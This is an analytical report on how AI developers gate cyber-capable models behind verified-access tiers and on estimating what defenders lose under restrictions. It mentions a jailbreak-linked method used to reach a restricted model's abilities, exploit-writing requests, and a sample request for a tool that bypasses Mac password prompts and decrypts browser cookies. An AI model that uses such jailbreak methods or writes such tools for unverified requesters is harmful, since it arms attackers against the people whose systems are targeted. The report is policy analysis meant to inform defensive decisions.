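OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what each level of access allowed in May. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, to check whether a fix has worked. For an ordinary user, the safeguards flag the chat, or GPT-5.5 declines and offers a version scanner and rules for searching logs. For a verified user, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a small vulnerable server to test it on. It declines if the verified user then asks it to run the exploit against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out that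 request too.

In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme, which it now calls Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives verified defenders the general model without the separate filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each set-up completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login:

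| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

On this test, the lower tier gives back almost nothing. But the test consists of requests that the general model refuses, and some of them would help a thief more than a defender. One sample request is for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. OpenAI recommends Blue for finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. These tasks make up most of the defensive work that a biology-style restriction would threaten.

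Blue users may be no worse off when they search for flaws. In a separate OpenAI test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits in one test, but the general model did better in a harder one under the standard limits.

Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, an early user, says GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't completed after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose to publish this testimonial, but it comes from the kind of specialist who would lose most without verified access.

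According to OpenAI, members in June could use the cyber model only for internal work and couldn't build it into anything they sold. Approval didn't include zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no copy of prompts and answers, and no contract could guarantee access to the model. By August the company had relaxed the ban on products. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that may put the models into security products and services.

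The newest model is the hardest to get. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, which helps those who can't pay, but only if they qualify for access.

### Anthropic's verification programme and Glasswing

Since 6 October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers, each covering the restricted Mythos models as well as Opus and Sonnet.

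| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Users | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detection, checking reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing power grids, flight systems, transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None set |

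An individual needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access has to show a recognised accreditation, a recent CVE credit or something similar. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier.

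Defense Access would give back most of what a reading B policy takes from incident responders. It is less clear how much it would give back to people who search for new flaws. Anthropic lists open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, among the tier's intended users. The tier covers checking whether a vulnerability is real, but exploit development requires the next tier up, which individuals cannot join. OpenAI is less restrictive here, since approved individuals can get Daybreak Red.

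For defenders who qualify, the wait for verified access matters little outside an emergency. Defense Access has a target of two days, while Commey's illustrative rate of 0.7 a year implies an average wait of about 17 months for an adequate substitute. But defenders who can't qualify may wait indefinitely, so an average across both groups wouldn't represent either one. Nearly all the loss under verified access would fall on people who are ineligible or never apply.

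Privacy terms also keep some defenders out. Anthropic requires members to let it retain data to watch for misuse, by default for 30 days with Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Organisations that already have an exemption can keep it for internal use. A planned alternative would store the data on the customer's own systems. Until that is available, a hospital that can't let patient records leave its control may have to go without access, even if it passes every other check.

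Project Glasswing is more selective, and about 200 organisations have joined in two rounds. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 do, Glasswing reaches one in a thousand of them. It can probably prevent a much larger share of the harm, because a flaw in widely used software does far more damage than one in a small company's website. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the partners added in June could affect more than 100 million people.

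Some defenders can benefit from the strongest models without using them directly. Anthropic argues that most of the risk comes from a user being able to steer a model, so a product that returns only a patch or an alert is much safer to offer widely. In August it began working with security companies to run Mythos 5 inside their products. A small clinic could get better alerts from its existing supplier without applying for access to the model. Such products can't replace open-ended research, though. For example, an engineer who doubts that a suggested patch is complete can't ask the model to attack it.

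No developer appears to have published a membership count. If OpenAI had verified 10,000 individuals, they would make up less than 0.2% of the security workforce, which ISC2 estimates at 5.5 million people. That share would understate the scheme's reach, because one approved organisation can cover many employees and many security workers never need dual-use help. It will be hard to estimate how much verified access gives back until developers publish how many people applied, how many they approved and what work they still blocked.

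### Whether biologists are easier to verify

The biology schemes rely much more on institutions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have a service agreement with the company, which reviews their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI says institutions must vouch for their misconduct policies, reporting channels and controls on insiders when they apply. Permitted uses include vaccine development and science education under an institution's supervision.

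Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program, which covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with the US government.

Biologists are probably easier to verify on average than cyber defenders, because an AI developer can ask a laboratory's managers or safety committee about an applicant. Someone who looks for flaws in open-source code may have no better evidence of good faith than a list of bugs they reported under a pseudonym.

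But an institution's word is limited evidence in biology. The military research institute behind the chikungunya proposal that Anthropic blocked could have filled in a form about misconduct policies. Checking the applicant also can't settle whether an experiment is defensive.

It is often easier to check that a task is authorised in security than in biology, because computer systems have owners who can give permission. A penetration test is legitimate if the system's owner agreed to it, and a developer can ask for evidence of that agreement or limit a tool to code the customer controls. A virus has no owner whose consent would make work on it legitimate. However, a biologist's identity is often easier to establish than a security professional's.

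Approval for security work also doesn't change Anthropic's biology safeguards, so a researcher who tests the software that screens DNA orders might have to pass both sets of checks.

### How much a weaker model recovers

A defender who stays unverified usually gets the fallback model. The loss is then the difference between what the strongest model would have achieved and what the fallback achieves. This difference is easy to confuse with the effect of the block itself.

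Anthropic's benchmark scores can understate the help a user would get when safeguards interrupt a model. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Anthropic scored a task as zero if safeguards interrupted Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. It did the same for Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks. Neither is a security test. In normal use, Opus would have taken over the interrupted tasks.

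On other tests, Anthropic let the fallback finish the interrupted tasks. On one of these, the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. That gap of about five points is a fair measure of how much the block and the fallback together lower scores on general coding work. The gap would presumably be larger on a test made up entirely of security tasks.

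For security tests, Anthropic's November results leave out Fable 5.2 and compare the Mythos models with Opus 5.5, whose safeguards it had switched off:

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 76.3% | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery | 89.6% | 78.3% | 81.3% |

CVE Rediscovery tests whether a model can find known flaws again. Mythos 5.2 finds 89.6% of them, so the loss would be 89.6 points if every blocked task counted as a zero. If defenders could use Opus 5.5 without safeguards instead, the loss would be 8.3 points. Opus still misses 18.7% of the flaws, nearly twice the 10.4% that Mythos misses, and the flaws that only Mythos finds are probably the difficult ones.

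Opus 5.5 also beat Mythos 5.1 on both tests. Mythos 5.1 came out at the start of September, and Opus 5.5 was in the verification programme by 6 October. A defender with the newest Opus model was therefore only about a month behind the best model of early September. Mythos 5.2 moved ahead again in November. The developer was testing its own models, but the results suggest that losing only the top model would delay defenders for a fairly short time.

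An unverified defender does much worse, for two reasons. First, Opus also blocks exploit development, so a score of zero for that task may be nearly accurate. Second, the fallback isn't always the newest Opus. When Fable 5.1's safeguards interrupted a test, Anthropic used Opus 5 to complete the biology tasks but the older Opus 4.8 to complete the cybersecurity tasks. In the US government's test of exploit writing that Mosk cites, Opus 4.8 scored a third lower than Mythos Preview. The developer could therefore reduce the loss by choosing a stronger fallback, without changing what the strongest model blocks.

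### Open-weight models

An open-weight model needs no application, and nobody can withdraw it, but whether it is good enough depends on the task.

Open-weight models come closest to closed models at finding flaws. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 when Anthropic reran the searches from the Amazon report. In early July, Tech Brew cited a Wall Street Journal report that a Chinese model performed about as well as Mythos at certain security tasks, such as finding bugs, for a fraction of the price of Opus 4.8. The first comparison used flaws that turned out to be easy to find, and the second covers only some tasks, so neither shows that open-weight models match Mythos on the hardest searches.

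Open models are further behind in exploit writing. In the government test, GLM-5.2 scored just over a third as high as Mythos Preview. Newer versions have come out since, and the gap may have narrowed.

Price probably isn't the main reason to choose or avoid an open model. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $40 per million written. An investigation in which it read ten million tokens and wrote one million would cost $120, far less than a day of an analyst's time.

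Hardware and staff are bigger obstacles. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up 500 gigabytes. Storing it in memory would take at least seven data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the extra memory needed to run it. A bank could buy the machines and hire people to run them, but a volunteer project with two maintainers couldn't.

Smaller organisations can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which solves the hardware problem but means sending attack data outside the organisation again. They can also run a small model on one machine, as the university did for looking up alerts. That works for routine tasks, but a small model would probably do much worse on unfamiliar malware. Some companies also won't allow Chinese models in their security work.

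Open-weight models reduce the loss for defenders who can run them. They also let attackers escape the restriction, and attackers have no purchasing rules or privacy policies to slow them down. If an open model can find a particular flaw, restricting Fable does not stop capable defenders or capable attackers from finding it.

The restriction then matters mostly for flaws that only the strongest models can find. Attackers with open models can't find those flaws yet, but they will once open models improve, and defenders could use the time in between to fix them. If open models need nine months to catch up, a defender with today's strongest model can find a flaw now and release a patch well before attackers can find it. Under the restriction, the defender would have to wait those nine months too, and would get the ability at the same time as attackers.

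The head start is worth less to organisations that patch slowly. An organisation that patches within nine months would avoid the exposure completely, but one that takes 491 days would still be exposed for about seven months after the open models caught up. That is much less than the roughly sixteen months it would face if the search began only then.

Nobody knows how long the head start is. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards against misuse. The head start would then end between December 2026 and June 2027. If the forecast is right, a restriction imposed in 2027 would take much less from defenders than one imposed in the spring of 2026, but it would also stop fewer attacks.

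### The suspension of June 2026

Nearly everyone lost access to the newest Claude models for the same 19 days in the summer of 2026. This is the closest thing so far to an experiment on what defenders lose.

The export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June formally covered only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. They included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains.

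The government cited national security. It presumably worried that foreign attackers could use the Amazon researchers' method to reach Mythos 5's abilities. It also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Alex Stamos, who organised the security leaders' open letter against the controls, called the suspension an "own goal" for the United States, according to Tech Brew. Critics also argued that tighter control of American models could push companies towards less restricted Chinese ones.

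Anthropic spent the following two weeks examining the Amazon report with the government and other partners. Weaker models could find the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tried could also reproduce the report's one exploit demonstration. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Substitutes would therefore have found all the flaws in that report. The report didn't contain any of the harder flaws that only Mythos could find, so this result doesn't apply to them.

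The suspension produced no measurement of what defenders lost, and their losses would have been hard to measure. The models had been out for three days, so few teams had come to depend on them. Fable 5 already blocked most searches for new vulnerabilities, so its ordinary users mainly lost help with coding and other tasks. Only a small group of Glasswing partners had Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 and rival models stayed available throughout, so defenders could switch without much trouble.

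Nineteen days is also very short compared with how long it takes to patch software or how long attackers take to find a flaw. If the suspension had delayed every finding by 19 days, and attackers were equally likely to start using each flaw at any point over two years, defenders would have lost about 2.6% of the protection from those findings. An effect that small would be hidden by normal month-to-month variation.

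Researchers could learn more from the way the suspension ended than from the suspension itself, because some organisations regained access before others. Some American organisations had Mythos 5 back on 26 June, while foreign partners were still waiting at the end of the month. In September, Mythos 5.1 was again available only to a set of US organisations. Researchers could compare how many serious flaws the two groups fixed over those months, and how many of the remaining flaws attackers exploited. They could partly account for other differences between the groups by using each organisation's record from before June. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

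The episode did reveal a weakness of relying on verified access. Verified users lose all their access on the day the government or the developer changes its mind, as the Glasswing partners found. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Any scheme with tiers and approvals makes some of these decisions centrally, however objective its criteria are, though OpenAI wrote in April that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

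### Who would be left out under reading C

Under reading C, where only verified professionals get looser safeguards, large companies with a security department would lose little. They can already apply for verified access, meet the technical requirements and appoint someone to handle the paperwork. Their suppliers can also build the strongest models into products.

Independent researchers would lose more. Anthropic's Defense Access might not cover someone who works alone and attaches a demonstration to every report, as Cornelißen's programme does. New testing firms face a similar barrier until they have been registered for a year. Both could try OpenAI instead, unless it became stricter too.

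Many people would never apply for verified access because they don't think of themselves as defenders. A programmer who notices something odd in a library might ask a model whether it is dangerous, but is unlikely to send in a photo ID first. Open-source projects depend on reports from a great many people like this, each of whom finds very few flaws. The rules for Fable 5.2 still let the programmer ask, but under reading C the classifier would block the question.

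Other defenders discover that they need access only when an attack is under way. A small company with no security staff has no reason to apply in advance. Two days is quick for a routine application, but the agent that broke into Hugging Face was active for only about four days. A developer could approve responders provisionally within an hour and check them properly afterwards. Attackers could also claim an emergency, so the provisional access would have to be narrow, perhaps limited to reading logs and malware. Even that would cover most of what Hugging Face's investigators were trying to do when the safeguards stopped them.

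## How large the forgone benefit would be

Suppose every large AI developer applied the same restriction for a year while open-weight models stayed available. For vulnerability work, the loss would depend on how many valid findings the restriction would block, counting only those that defenders would not make another way and that would have led to a fix in time. Multiplying that number by the chance that attackers would exploit such a flaw, and by the average harm if they did, gives the loss. Public records are fairly good evidence of how often attackers exploit known flaws, but the evidence is much weaker on which flaws attackers would have found by themselves and how much damage they would have done.

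### How often attackers exploit a flaw, and how soon

In the first half of 2026, attackers began exploiting 495 flaws, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in those months, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023. It has fallen because many more CVEs are being published, not because attackers have become less active. Compared with the previous half-year, published CVEs rose by 45% and newly exploited flaws by 10%.

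Attackers seem to use AI-found flaws about as often as others. VulnCheck knows of attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%). The rate for CVEs credited to Anthropic is lower, at 2 of 442 (0.45%), but with only two cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.6%. Many of these CVEs are also recent, and attackers often take a long time to use a flaw:

| First known attack | Share of the 495 flaws |
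|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 32% |
| More than a year after | 30% |

The median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 2–5 days, with no clear change since 2022, using the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. This figure is shorter mainly because it includes only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days. In demonstrations, AI can turn a public patch into an exploit within hours, but neither dataset shows attackers doing this on a large scale.

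Given these delays, a user who installs every patch within a month would have the fix before the first known attack for about 61% of the exploited flaws. Most organisations are slower. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) gives a median patching time of 43 days, up from 32. Lbath and colleagues also note Verizon's finding that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025.

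### Whether attackers would have found the same flaw

The 1.4% applies to flaws that are already public. Attackers have to find an unreported flaw before they can use it, so the share they would exploit is the share they would rediscover multiplied by the share of those they would then use.

Two studies from 2017, before AI models could search for flaws, estimated how often a known flaw is independently found by someone else. The research organisation RAND put the rate at about 5.7% a year for privately held flaws. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, estimated that 15–20% of the flaws in its data were independently found again within a year. Its data came from heavily searched software such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers, which probably explains much of the difference.

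Rediscovery now seems more common. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that reports had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day. He added that duplicates, which had never happened before, were now arriving daily. Several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day, according to kernel documentation described in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. One participant on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) argued that people should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

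None of these accounts gives a rate, but Garrity's count allows a rough estimate. He found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger then listed 202 fixed flaws. If the 18 were among them, about 9% had been fixed independently within five months at most. At a constant rate, that is roughly 20% a year. Some of the 18 fixes may have been accidental.

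Tests of whether AI models can rediscover known software flaws have had mixed results. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave models the files containing flaws that AI had found before. The models could find most of these flaws again, but no single run did, and different models missed different flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six bugs linked to Claude Mythos. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none.

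The loss doesn't always grow with the rediscovery rate, because other defenders may rediscover the flaw too. Suppose attackers and the remaining defenders each have an independent chance p of finding it. The restriction causes harm only if attackers find the flaw and the other defenders don't, and the probability of that is p(1 − p). This is 5% when p is 5.7% and 16% when p is 20%. It peaks at 25% when p is 50%, then falls to 9% when p is 90%. It can exceed 25% only if attackers are better than defenders at finding substitutes, as Moussouris argues they are.

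PHP2Shell is the nickname for a set of PHP flaws patched on 21 October 2026. Three parties reported the same one within six weeks, which shows how quickly different people can find the same flaw. Attackers were using it by 17 October, four days before the patch, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). If the attackers had found it independently, the defenders' work may have prevented months of unnoticed attacks. But if the details leaked while the defenders were preparing the patch, their discovery may have caused the early attacks.

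### Harm per exploited flaw

No official agency appears to publish losses per exploited flaw, so they have to be estimated from broader figures. The US Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy $57–109 billion in 2016. According to Tenable, 31% of breaches in Verizon's latest data began with an exploited vulnerability. Doubling VulnCheck's half-year count suggests that attackers start using about 990 flaws a year. If the breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability caused 31% of the losses, the average harm is $18–34 million per flaw, with a midpoint of $26 million.

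This estimate is crude because it combines losses from 2016 with attack data from 2025 and 2026, and leaves out losses in other countries. It also counts all the harm as coming from newly exploited flaws, although attackers keep using old ones.

Losses also vary widely around the average. *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (Romanosky, 2016) found that the median data breach cost about $170,000 but the mean was almost $6 million, because a few breaches were extremely expensive. Losses probably vary even more from flaw to flaw, since one flaw can lead to thousands of breaches.

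*PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) reports that every PHP version from the last decade had at least one of the flaws it describes, so attacks using them could have been expensive. The attacks reported so far were much narrower. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries.

Suppose one of the year's 990 exploited flaws causes half of all the harm, about $13 billion, and the others cause $13 million each. The average is still $26 million. If a restriction led to 13 more exploited flaws a year, the loss in most years would be about $170 million, but about once in 75 years the 13 would include the big flaw and the loss would exceed $13 billion. The losses in a few ordinary years would therefore be a poor guide to the true cost of a restriction.

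### The worked estimate

CVE records are the best unit for counting findings because VulnCheck's exploitation rate is per CVE. They leave out many fixes that never get a CVE number, including most of Mozilla's. A patch usually exists by the time a CVE appears, so "fixed in time" here mostly means that users installed the patch in time. Also applying the low fix rates for raw reports would count the same delay twice.

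Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. That is an increase of about 50,000, or 60,000 at an annual rate. AI might account for all of it, but only 2,290 records name an AI system as the finder, or about 2,750 at an annual rate. That count is a minimum, because most records don't name any tool. The middle case assumes AI accounts for half the increase.

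| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings a year | 2,750 | 30,000 | 60,000 | Low: measured minimum. High: measured increase, all assumed to come from AI. Middle: assumed |
| Share blocked, readings A and B | 100% | 100% | 100% | By definition, with no exceptions for partners |
| Share blocked, reading C | 10% | 30% | 70% | Low: assumed. Others: assumed from credits to new finders |
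| Share not recovered | 14% | 40% | 80% | Low: measured on exploit writing. Others: assumed |
| Share fixed in time | 26% | 40% | 61% | Low and high: measured substitutes for the true share. Middle: assumed |
| Share attackers would find | 5.7% | 20% | 50% | Low: measured before AI. Middle: inferred from the ledger. High: measured on six bugs |
| Share attackers would then use | 0.45% | 1.4% | 2.7% | Measured on published flaws |
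| Harm per exploited flaw | $18m | $26m | $34m | Derived from 2016 losses |

The low figure for the share of the lost benefit that defenders wouldn't recover comes from an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, developed exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. The high figure assumes that most defenders can't run such a model or can't find the hardest flaws with it.

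For reading C, the relevant figure is the share of findings made by people without verified access. Nobody has measured it, but 43% of records in 2026 named a finder, and first-time finders received 70% of those named credits. Multiplying the two gives 30%. This may be too high even for a middle case, because many first-time finders could probably get verified. Much of the increase in records also came from large vendors such as Oracle and Microsoft, which would easily qualify.

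The calculation for reading B, which blocks all dual-use work, goes as follows:

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings, all blocked | 2,750 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Not recovered | 385 | 12,000 | 48,000 |
| Would have been fixed in time | 100 | 4,800 | 29,280 |
| Attackers would have found | 5.7 | 960 | 14,640 |
| Attackers would have used | 0.03 | 13 | 395 |
| Harm | $0.5 million | $350 million | $13.4 billion |

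Reading C multiplies the last two rows by 10%, 30% or 70%.

Reading A also blocks help with repairing known flaws, so its estimate needs an extra step. At the rate of January to October, about 107,700 CVE records would appear in 2026. Subtracting the lost findings leaves about 95,700 in the middle case. If losing AI help meant that users fixed 1% fewer of these flaws in time, and attackers exploited 1.4% of the additional unfixed flaws, that would add 13 exploited flaws. The high case uses 5% and 2.7%, which adds 81. The low case adds none. The percentage of repairs lost is an assumption in all three cases.

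| Reading | Extra exploited flaws a year: low / middle / high | Harm: low / middle / high |
|---|---|---|
| A: nearly everything blocked | 0.03 / 27 / 476 | $0.5 million / $700 million / $16 billion |
| B: all dual-use work blocked | 0.03 / 13 / 395 | $0.5 million / $350 million / $13 billion |
| C: verified professionals exempt | 0.003 / 4 / 277 | $0.05 million / $105 million / $9 billion |

Attackers start using roughly 990 flaws a year. Under reading B, the middle case would raise that number by about 1.4% and the high case by 40%. People would certainly notice a rise as large as the high case.

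The number of valid findings affects the result most, because its high value is 22 times its low value. The share attackers would find comes next, with a high-to-low ratio of about 9, followed by the share they would use and the share not recovered, each with a ratio of about 6. The share fixed in time matters much less. Harm per flaw also varies little in the table, but only because it is an average.

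The extremes are unlikely because every input would have to be at its lowest or highest at the same time. If the inputs were independent, combining their ranges on a logarithmic scale would make the estimate uncertain by a factor of about ten in either direction, or roughly 1 to 130 extra exploited flaws for reading B. But attackers search hardest for flaws they can use, so multiplying the average rates of finding and using a flaw may underestimate the total.

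The estimate also uses findings made under the 2026 safeguards, which already blocked some searches. Without any safeguards, defenders would presumably have found more.

### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

The value of each fix also depends on how many similar flaws remain. Fixing one of only a few may leave an attacker with nothing to use, but when flaws are plentiful, the attacker can choose another. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that attackers take cheaper routes when those work, and that a stolen password is often cheaper than a new exploit. The estimate does not account for such switching, so it may be too high.

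Earlier studies disagreed on whether finding flaws leaves fewer to find. A 2005 study of mature software found no clear decline, while a 2006 study found fewer vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system after years of audits. In 2026, some practitioners expected the surge to end once AI had searched the existing code.

Lbath and colleagues found no sign yet that the supply of bugs is running low. From July to October, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate. The age of a bug is known for most Linux kernel records but for only 2–3% of others, so the increase may not hold for software in general. A surge in reports of old bugs is also likely when people start clearing them out, whether or not the supply later runs low.

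New code adds flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites the researcher Andrew Lohn's view that AI will probably lead to more products to defend, and more complex ones, although it may also help people design safer software. In *X.js* (2026), 125 of 278 advisories for Node.js packages in 2026 (45%) involved a type of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package, compared with at most 10% in any year through 2024. The flaws could be in different code, so these advisories don't prove that old bugs came back. In AI agents and tools, such advisories typically came 11 days apart.

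Searching for flaws can reduce the total even when new code keeps adding more. Suppose developers add 10,000 flaws a year and defenders find 10% of the existing flaws each year. The total settles at 100,000, where additions and discoveries balance. If AI doubles the share found to 20%, the total eventually falls to 50,000. Defenders find more flaws at first, but discoveries eventually return to 10,000 a year. A later drop in CVE numbers therefore wouldn't mean that AI searches had become useless. A restriction that halved the share found could let the total climb back to 100,000 over several years.

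### Models of defenders' access to AI

Only a few published models vary defenders' access to AI. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between a defender and an attacker. Before the race, an AI developer chooses whether to release an AI model to both sides, to defenders first or to neither. The defender has to find a flaw and then write, test and release a patch, which users install over about nine weeks. The attacker has to build an exploit, either by finding the flaw or by working backwards from the patch.

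Each side tries one step a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on its model. If a step succeeds with probability κ, it takes 1/κ weeks on average, so adding these up gives the average time to finish. With Mythos Preview, the defender's probabilities are 0.31 for finding the flaw, 0.31 for writing the patch and 0.37 for testing it, and release takes one more week. That makes 10.2 weeks. The attacker's are 0.31 and 0.26, which makes 7.1 weeks. The same arithmetic gives four combinations, assuming that anyone without Mythos Preview uses Claude Opus 4.6:

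| Who has Mythos Preview | Patch released after | Exploit ready after |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Neither side | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Only the attacker | 13.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |

Landolt and colleagues don't consider the last combination, but it most closely resembles a restriction that attackers can get around and defenders can't. Under that combination, the patch comes six weeks after the exploit instead of three. If the restriction slows both sides, the defender loses much less.

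In the paper's preferred example, the developer does best by giving defenders the model 24 weeks early, which lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, compared with 0.34 if it releases the model to everyone. This supports something like reading C, provided that attackers stay behind. If the developer releases better and better models to both sides at once, attacks become more frequent and defenders are hardly better off.

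The probabilities are the weak point. Five AI "experts" running on GPT-5.1 estimated them from benchmarks, and they rated patch writing as easier than exploit writing for every model. But when Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested models in five non-public software environments for *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, repair scores were higher than attack scores in only two. After a defending model had stopped the first exploit, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 tests.

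Commey allows attackers to find substitutes while selected defenders have early access. The head start is useful only if those defenders deploy their protection before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ_S and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of this is:

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

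With Commey's illustrative λ_S of 0.95 a year and a six-month head start, defenders would succeed 74% of the time if they need three months on average, but only 25% of the time if they need 491 days, the average for health care organisations. In Commey's simulations, each of the four release policies performs best under some assumptions, so the model can't be used to determine which one is right.

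### Incident response and training

For incident response, the loss is most naturally measured in hours per incident. Nobody appears to have measured how many hours AI saves in investigating a typical intrusion, so the estimates below assume 4 hours in the low case, 20 in the middle case and 60 in the high case. The middle figure is in line with Hugging Face's account of finishing an investigation in hours instead of days. The estimates also assume that responders fail to recover 10%, 50% or 90% of this help through other models.

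Reading A would block help in every incident. Reading B would block it only by mistake, in an assumed 2%, 19% or 50% of incidents. The 19% comes from the refusal rate that Campbell and colleagues measured for incident response prompts on models from 2024. For reading C, the shares of responders without verification are again 10%, 30% and 70%.

| Reading | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 hours | 10 hours | 54 hours |
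| B | under a minute | 1.9 hours | 27 hours |
| C | a few seconds | 0.6 hours | 19 hours |

The middle figure for reading B averages many incidents with no block and a few in which responders lose ten hours. It measures analysts' time, and losing that time doesn't always give the attacker longer inside the network. Converting the hours into money would require knowing how much damage an intruder does per hour, which could be nothing or millions of dollars.

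The benefit to training is even harder to estimate because nobody has measured any of the factors involved. Changing three of them tenfold each would change the result a thousandfold, so a single figure would only seem precise.

### Two objections to the estimate

The estimate leaves out the attacks a restriction would prevent. Preventing them wouldn't reduce the defensive loss, but it could outweigh it. Assuming each exploited flaw does the same average harm, reading B would break even in the middle case if it stopped attackers from exploiting 13 other flaws a year, or about one in 75 of the flaws they start using. In the high case, it would have to stop them from exploiting 395.

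It is unclear whether a restriction would achieve even the smaller number. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI's effect on how often attacks happen is still unknown. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether identity checks reduce misuse, and they estimate that restricting the strongest models delays the spread of these abilities by only months. But stopping one catastrophic attack could be worth more than hundreds of ordinary fixes.

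A restriction that slowed attackers would also reduce the loss. If attackers found 10% of the missed flaws instead of 20%, the middle estimate for reading B would fall from 13 exploited flaws to about 7. The estimate leaves this out because the definition of the forgone benefit holds attackers' access constant.

The other objection is that one year's figures leave out defenders' gains from better models. If a future model doubled the number of findings and helped users fix 60% of them in time instead of 40%, the middle estimate for reading B would triple to about 40 exploited flaws. Better open-weight models could offset some of that increase by helping defenders recover more of the blocked work, although attackers could use them too.

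The losses can also build up, because a flaw that nobody finds this year is still there next year. With a 20% chance of rediscovery each year, attackers would find about 67% of such flaws within five years. If defenders never found the flaws they missed, one year of reading B would eventually lead to about 45 exploited flaws instead of 13. The total would be much closer to 13 if open-weight models caught up after eight months and defenders used them promptly.

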